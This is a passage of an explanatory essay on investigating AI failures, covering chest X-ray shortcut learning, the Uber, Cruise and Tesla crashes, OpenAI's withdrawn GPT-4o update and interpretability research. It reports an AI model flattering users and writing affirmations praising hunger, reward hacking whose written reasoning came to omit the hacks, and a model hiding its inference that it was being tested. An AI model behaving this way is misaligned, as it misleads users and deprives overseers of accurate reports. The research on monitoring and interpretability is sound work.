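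Models can also learn the shortcut during pretraining. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models pretrained on X-rays and text, without training them further for the task. Five were better at detecting collapsed lungs when the patient had a drain, and the sixth was no better than guessing at detecting them in the main test.

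*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and seemingly more encouraging result. A final layer trained on one of those six models got an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But the researchers appear to have compared patients with drains only against other patients labelled as having drains. The drain cannot help the model in such a comparison, so a small gap would not show that the model ignores drains. The labels were also unreliable, since three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain".

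Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, can also miss a condition and still explain their answer fluently. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested five open models on 432 cases of collapsed lung. Two models found none of them and gave explanations such as that the lungs were fully expanded. Two others found 38% and 67%.

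The drain shortcut cannot explain this failure, because one of the two models reported a drain in 53% of 150 such images and still found no collapse. A version of that model with ten times as many parameters found only 4% of the collapsed lungs. Another model, MedGemma, did improve with size, from 38% to 57%. The paper's title slightly overstates the case against aggregate accuracy, since the two failing models scored only 53% and 52% overall, barely above guessing. MedGemma supports the title better, because it had the best overall accuracy, 70%, but wrongly reported another condition, atelectasis, in 68% of the images without it.

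The strongest commercial models also give answers that the image does not support. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on chest X-rays and other medical images. After the researchers digitally erased the abnormality, the models still reported it in 41% to 62% of images. Some erasures were imperfect, and specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 they checked. On those 20, the models still reported the abnormality 43% of the time. They never reported it on a blank image, so something in the rest of the picture must have prompted the answer.

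Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model on matched images with and without the abnormality. It reported only 9.6% of the erased abnormalities and was about as accurate as the commercial models when the abnormality was present. On unedited colonoscopy images, however, it did no better than before. A further version, also trained on ordinary images, did improve on them. Zech and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the choice of training images matters more than their number. With the number of patients fixed, the drop in accuracy at the new hospital almost disappeared when pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals.

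## Three automated-driving crashes and who could explain them

When a neural network misses a patient's collapsed lung, the patient has little evidence beyond the X-ray and the wrong answer. Automated cars leave much better records because their computers log what the sensors detected, how the software labeled it and what the software did next. Such logs helped explain how an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, how a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman in Florida in 2019, and how a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. In each case, the explanation depended on logs that the company had and did not require reading a neural network's weights.

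### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at a place without a crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software approached at about 44 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from data that Uber supplied. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

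| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
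| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, so a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The same; an alert sounded and the software planned to slow gently |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator had begun to steer 0.02 seconds earlier and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### The classifier's mistake and the engineers' rules

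A classifier in Uber's software first labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or unknown. Rules that engineers designed then governed how the software predicted the object's path and when it could brake.

The classifier never labeled Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB based its explanation on the labels the classifier gave, not on why it gave them. Classifiers of this kind are usually neural networks. The training data may have included few people walking beside a bicycle, or the classifier may have relied on a shortcut, as the chest X-ray networks relied on drains.

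The crash need not have been fatal even with the wrong labels, because software that tracked only Herzberg's steady movement towards the car's lane could have slowed the car. But whenever the label changed, a rule made the software discard the object's earlier positions and treat it as new. Another rule made it treat unknown objects as stationary, and it generally assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The software therefore kept losing the evidence that she was crossing.

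The best-known rule, about jaywalkers, probably mattered less. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers. The software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross, but it could still predict a crossing from the person's movement if it kept labeling them as a pedestrian. It never labeled Herzberg as a pedestrian, so it never applied this rule to her. The NTSB describes the problem somewhat inconsistently. In one passage it says the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk, but in others it describes the missing assumption as a limit on predicting paths.

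The braking rules then used up the remaining time. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and capped how quickly the braking force could build up. If avoiding a crash required exceeding either limit, the software held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked whether the danger was real. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

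A rough calculation shows what these rules cost. A car traveling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 28 \text{ metres}$$

to stop from 44.6 mph, which is 19.9 metres per second. Uber's limit on the build-up of braking raises this to about 42 metres, a distance the car covered in 2.1 seconds. The software had been tracking Herzberg for 3.5 seconds by that point, so if it had predicted her path by then, it could have stopped within its own limits. It recognized the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even then, braking as hard as the road allowed (0.92 g), with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 15.

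Uber had introduced the delay because it reasonably worried about false alarms. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, and needless hard braking could have caused more of these collisions. But Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

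### The operator and Uber's changes

Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video of operators. The NTSB added that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer.

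After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also phased out the one-second delay and let the car brake to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in the car. None of these changes required knowing why the classifier had mislabeled Herzberg. Keeping the tracking history, for instance, makes a wrong label less dangerous whatever its cause.

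Anyone can read this explanation, since the NTSB published its report and more than 400 pages of supporting documents. However, it is of limited use to a bereaved family because federal law bars NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign legal blame.

### The Cruise taxi that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, then moved again with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived.

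The engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed the crash for the companies. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's position. Fortune (2024) reports that the software had labeled the crash a side collision, so the taxi began to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

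Pulling over is a sensible response to a scrape with another car, because a taxi stopped in the road blocks traffic and may cause another crash. Some of the rules in Tempe were dangerous in themselves, but the pull-over rule was dangerous mainly because the software misjudged what had happened. A more cautious rule could still have prevented the dragging, such as one requiring the car to stay where it was after any contact with a person until it had located that person.

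### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles the morning after the crash. According to a statement by Cruise, the department later said that the company had failed to disclose at this meeting that the taxi had moved forward again and dragged the woman. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). It criticized poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the firm did not find deliberate deceit. According to the firm, Cruise staff had meant to play the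 full video and let officials draw their own conclusions, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and the staff did not mention it.

The law firm's finding of no plan to deceive at the meeting did not clear Cruise of giving regulators a false account. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a $1.5 million penalty over crash reports that left out the dragging. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

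The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had already given reasons for caution in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), noting that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Logs of what the software did also don't always show what the people watching it noticed, and the investigation could not settle what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that evening.

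The public got the report less than four months after the crash. Cruise was willing to share it, but a judge at California's Public Utilities Commission had also ordered the company to submit it as part of a settlement proceeding, as Cruise acknowledged in a filing. Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, read five news stories about it and thought the writers of four had probably not read the report.

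After the crash, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### How the Benavides family got Tesla's data

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

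After a crash, a Tesla normally packages its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video showing what the car detected and what the software decided. Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo sued in 2022, and the court later combined the two cases. The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had found some camera footage and logs but no snapshot, and it concluded that the car had never sent one. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) tells what happened next:

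- In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them.
- In October 2024 the two sides inspected the computers together, and Tesla recovered more logs but still produced no snapshot.
- The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the complete snapshot, and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

The Spokesman-Review reports that a self-described hacker found the snapshot while working from a Starbucks in South Florida. Electrek (2025), citing trial transcripts, reports that the car had uploaded it within about three minutes of the crash.

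Electrek accuses Tesla of lying and withholding evidence. The plaintiffs made the same accusation before the trial and asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish Tesla by ruling in their favor. She refused in April 2025. She found Tesla negligent in failing to locate the data but was not persuaded that it had deliberately hidden or tried to destroy the data. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and analyzing the snapshot. Carelessness affected the family much as concealment would have. They got the data five and a half years after the crash, and only because the police had kept the computers and the family's lawyers and experts kept looking.

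### What each side said caused the crash

Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame. He had told the emergency operator that he wasn't looking, and he accepted that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake.

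The plaintiffs agreed that McGee had driven badly but said Tesla had made such a crash likely. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that support their argument. The owner's manual stated that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on anywhere, including this unlit two-lane road. In three months McGee received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often got around them by pulling over, putting the car in park and driving on with Autopilot again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. McGee said he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

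The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. The plaintiffs claimed that the logs would prove the car's radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which is almost four seconds of travel at 62 mph. The car gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, with a visual alert but no explanation.

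The logs did not show why the car failed to brake. Its emergency braking could work at up to 90 mph, but the two sides disagreed over whether pressing the accelerator had disabled it. Even the plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, had not concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on. The plaintiffs could still make their case by persuading a jury that Tesla should have designed Autopilot differently, which did not require finding a fault in a network.

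### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% to blame for a fatal crash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). Tesla was held liable for about $43 million of the roughly $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. It had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

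A jury does not write a report, so its reasons must partly be inferred. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main claims of bad design, that Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and that it did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The verdict suggests that the jury accepted both. The jury also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data, which may have influenced the punitive damages.

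In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the 11th Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They asked the court to reverse the verdict, order a new trial or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that also filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

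### How many miles it takes to meet a rare event

Developers cannot find every dangerous situation by driving around until it happens. If an event occurs on average once in N miles, the chance of not meeting it in n miles is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-n/N}$$

If an event occurs on average once every N miles, a 95% chance of meeting it at least once in n miles requires the chance of never meeting it to be 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3N. For an event that occurs once in 10 million miles, that is about 30 million miles of driving, which would take a fleet of 100 cars, each covering 200 miles a day, about four years. The fleet would probably meet the event too few times to measure how often the software handles it safely. Any major change to the software would also make the earlier results less informative.

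Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Over that distance, they had only about a 5% chance of meeting a particular event that occurs once in 10 million miles. But there are many kinds of rare event, so meeting an unfamiliar one is fairly common. If there were 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles, a car would meet one every 10,000 miles on average. Uber's cars would have met about 56 such events on this route and still never encountered roughly 95% of the kinds.

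Herzberg's crash only partly fits this picture. Uber's operators had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of the road, and their training covered it. It was an edge case for the software because the designers had not allowed for it, though they had good reason to expect it. A developer can stage a situation like this on a test track. The British group Thatcham Research did so after the crash, using a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. But someone has to think of a situation before they can stage it, just as someone had to think of checking X-rays without chest drains.

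### Driverless taxis and Autopilot since then

Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By its own comparison, they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The comparison depends on how Waymo estimated the human crash rate, but moderate errors in that estimate would not eliminate the gap.

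Deaths alone are too rare to compare in this way. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect about 1.5 deaths if humans drove Waymo's distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in five chance of driving that far without a death. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were less deadly than human drivers, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death.

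A good average can also hide a specific fault, as it did with the chest X-rays. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations, so the school district had evidence independent of Waymo's logs.

The safety of driver-assistance systems like Autopilot also depends on the driver. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility. The inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles and could lead to a recall. Recently, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In this crash, an official investigation supported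 the kind of explanation that Tesla had offered in the Benavides case.

Other crashes may never get a public explanation. In September 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). A settlement may be the best outcome for a grieving family, but it means no jury examines the evidence in open court.

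### Who obtained the records

The three explanations used similar material but reached the public in different ways:

| | Tempe | San Francisco | Key Largo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software perceived | An object whose label kept changing | A side collision | The stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked car |
| Main design question | Why it discarded her track and delayed braking | Why it moved again after hitting someone | Why Autopilot was available on that road to that driver |
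| Who obtained the records | A federal agency | A law firm and engineers working for the companies | The plaintiffs' experts |
| Time from crash to public explanation | 20 months | Under 4 months | Over 6 years |

Investigators the companies hired produced the fastest explanation. The slowest came from a lawsuit against a company that said it could not find the data. The NTSB's explanation is the most complete of the three, and it did not depend on whether Herzberg's family could pay for experts. But the NTSB investigates only some crashes, so most injured people have to rely on the company or the courts. American courts let each side demand documents from the other, which is how the Benavides family made progress. The European Union has adopted its own rules on access to evidence.

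Uber's log was informative because the software passed named labels and predicted paths from one step to the next, much as a concept bottleneck model passes on named concepts. Investigators could see that the label changed, the track disappeared and braking was delayed, without knowing how the classifier worked inside. Logs from some newer systems may reveal less because the software has fewer such steps. Since 2024, Tesla's Full Self-Driving has used networks trained end to end, from camera images to driving commands. If such a system hit a pedestrian, a log of images and commands might show that it failed to brake but not whether it had mistaken the pedestrian for something else or misjudged where the pedestrian was going. Investigators could rerun the software on altered images to find out, but they would need a working copy from the company as well as the log.

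## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. They give a plausible reason for the change in the model's behaviour, but a user who acted on a bad answer could not learn from them why the model gave her that answer. A chatbot's conversation log contains the user's messages and the replies, without intermediate labels like those Uber's test car recorded.

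### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to its second and longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one case reported by Bloomberg and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

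By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update.

### How the rewards may have tipped

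OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings can reward flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as models exploiting quirks in the people who rate them instead of giving better answers.

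Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users give them 0.4 and 0.9. Two separate changes each add 0.1 to the weight on user ratings, and the main signal gets the rest of the weight:

| Weight on user ratings | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
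|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (before the update) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 (either change alone) | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 (both changes) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training still favours honesty if only one of the changes is made, but it favours flattery if both are. The actual mechanism may have been more complicated, because OpenAI has not published its real weights and the real changes differed in kind.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

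Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

The A/B test result was weaker evidence than it looked because the test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and training had just begun to reward similar ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well on such a test, much as the pneumonia model did well on test patients from the same hospitals whose data it had learned the asthma pattern from.

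Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their complaints were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the update's good metrics more weight than a few testers' unease and released it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

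OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Like most of Uber's changes after the Tempe crash, these changes did not require anyone to work out what was happening inside the network.

### A cause for the change, but not for one answer

The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good outage postmortem (Willison, 2025), the report engineers write after an online service fails. The comparison is apt because a postmortem traces a failure to a change somebody made and to the checks that missed it, which is what other engineers need to know.

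The second account is incomplete evidence about the cause, though. The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI removed the whole update in response, so there is little doubt that something in it was responsible. OpenAI could have tried to find out which part by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, but neither account reports such an experiment. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and writes only that each change "may have played a part". In the first account, it more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI was also investigating itself, whereas in Tempe a federal agency investigated.

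Even a proven cause would not explain an individual answer. Suppose the old version endorsed one kind of reckless plan in 2% of conversations and the new one in 6%. Two thirds of the new version's endorsements would be due to the update, but nobody could tell whether the endorsement a particular user received was one of them. A researcher could get closer by running that user's conversation many times through both versions and comparing how often each endorsed the plan. This would require the withdrawn model and whatever ChatGPT had remembered about the user, both of which OpenAI holds.

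### What one family could see

Families who sue over a death need an explanation of specific conversations. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court that October.

Her complaint quoted many of her son's conversations, so she had more evidence than most people harmed by a model's output. But she told a US Senate committee in September 2025 that the company had not let her see his last messages, claiming they were trade secrets. Even a full transcript would not have shown why the model wrote what it did or how far its words contributed to his death.

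In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead, which allowed Garcia's lawyers to seek internal documents on how the company had designed and tested the product. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury will examine that evidence, as in the Tesla fire-truck case.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

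Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If GPT-4o had written "the user wants encouragement, so I will agree", an investigator would have had something close to an explanation. But a model's written reasoning can omit the factors that led to the answer, and training can make such omissions more common.

Google measured this in a small training run that was not part of any product. The run involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*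 (2026):

- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone judging the run by its reasoning alone would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and gives this run as an example of why.

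Nearly two thirds of the hacks still appeared in the written reasoning at the end of the run, so it remained informative. But an investigator can conclude little from the absence of a motive in that reasoning. More capable models may also need to write less down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*). He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

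### Translating a model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model can bypass what it writes and examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to translate these numbers into words and back:

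$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

The first copy turns an activation h into a description in ordinary language. The second receives only the description and produces ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training rewards both copies for making ĥ close to h, so the description has to contain information about h.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had inferred that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. The descriptions can also include inferences about a user, such as gender or occupation. In a case like GPT-4o's, an investigator might use them to check whether the model had inferred that a user was in distress before it encouraged her.

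Training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true. The two copies could in principle learn wording that helps the second reconstruct the numbers but misleads a human reader, much as concept scores can leak information their names don't suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that any single description is right.

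Lindsey takes a similarly mixed view. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how a network works, which has proved difficult, and now focuses on applications that could produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Much of its recent work has been investigating particular incidents, such as cyberattacks that Claude carried out on real systems. Google DeepMind's team similarly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

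Cammarata is more hopeful about the older ambition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that single neurons mix unrelated jobs. Almost no neurons made sense in the last layer of one well-known image network, but he reports that at least 99% did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters (the numbers set by training). If he is right, investigations would be easier, but investigators who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to work out which ones produced a given reply.

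All these methods require access to the model's internals. Outsiders can apply them to models that anyone can download, but ChatGPT users cannot apply them to the model that produced their answers.

### Language models built to be readable

A few groups have tried to build language models that are interpretable by design, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, which removes most of the network's connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

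They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records which type it was. A later step finds that mark and copies its type. Removing everything outside a circuit did not reduce performance on its task, but removing the circuit severely reduced it.

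Researchers found a fault in another circuit by reading it, before anyone had seen the fault in use. Python lists open and close with square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. The model detects nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. For a nested list with two opening brackets, the average is 0.2 after 10 symbols but only 0.05 after 40, which is lower than the 0.1 for a simple list of 10 symbols. The researchers predicted that the model would therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar capability failed in the same way. Supporters of readable models hope for this kind of advance warning, but each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work, on tasks picked because they seemed simple.

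Making models sparse greatly reduces their capability. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, while the largest ordinary models have tens of thousands of times as many. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They have begun using them instead as readable stand-ins for parts of ordinary models, but the results are preliminary. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could make sense of many of the remaining weights individually, which was not true of the ordinary models it tested.

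Concept bottleneck language models have grown much larger. Steerling, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), uses more than 100,000 concepts, and its developers hope to reach millions. In February 2026 the company behind it, Guide Labs, released a version with eight billion parameters, which is large enough for general text but small compared with the leading commercial models. Steerling adds up the concepts' contributions, so a reader can see which of them made a particular next word more likely, though no one could check so many concepts by hand.

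*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that concept bottlenecks in language models also face the trade-off over bypasses seen earlier with bird photographs. One design trains the bypass to contain no information about the named concepts, but people still cannot interpret what it does contain.

With a model of this kind, OpenAI might have noticed before release that a concept such as "agreeing with the user" was contributing more to the replies. Its engineers would still have needed the training records to connect the change to the thumbs-up ratings.

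## European law on explaining automated decisions and the harm they cause

In most of the cases so far, the company or public body responsible for a model held the records that could explain its errors. European Union (EU) law gives people two ways to seek some of that information. Someone refused credit by an automated system can demand an explanation, and someone injured by a defective product can ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose evidence. The explanations companies usually give describe how a system reached a decision, but rarely let a person tell whether the decision was wrong. The rules on evidence are more helpful for finding that out, but they cover injury and damage, not a refused loan.

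### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. A credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

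The authority ordered the agency to give her this information. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". Oddly, the score indicated very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the law. CK still received nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act.

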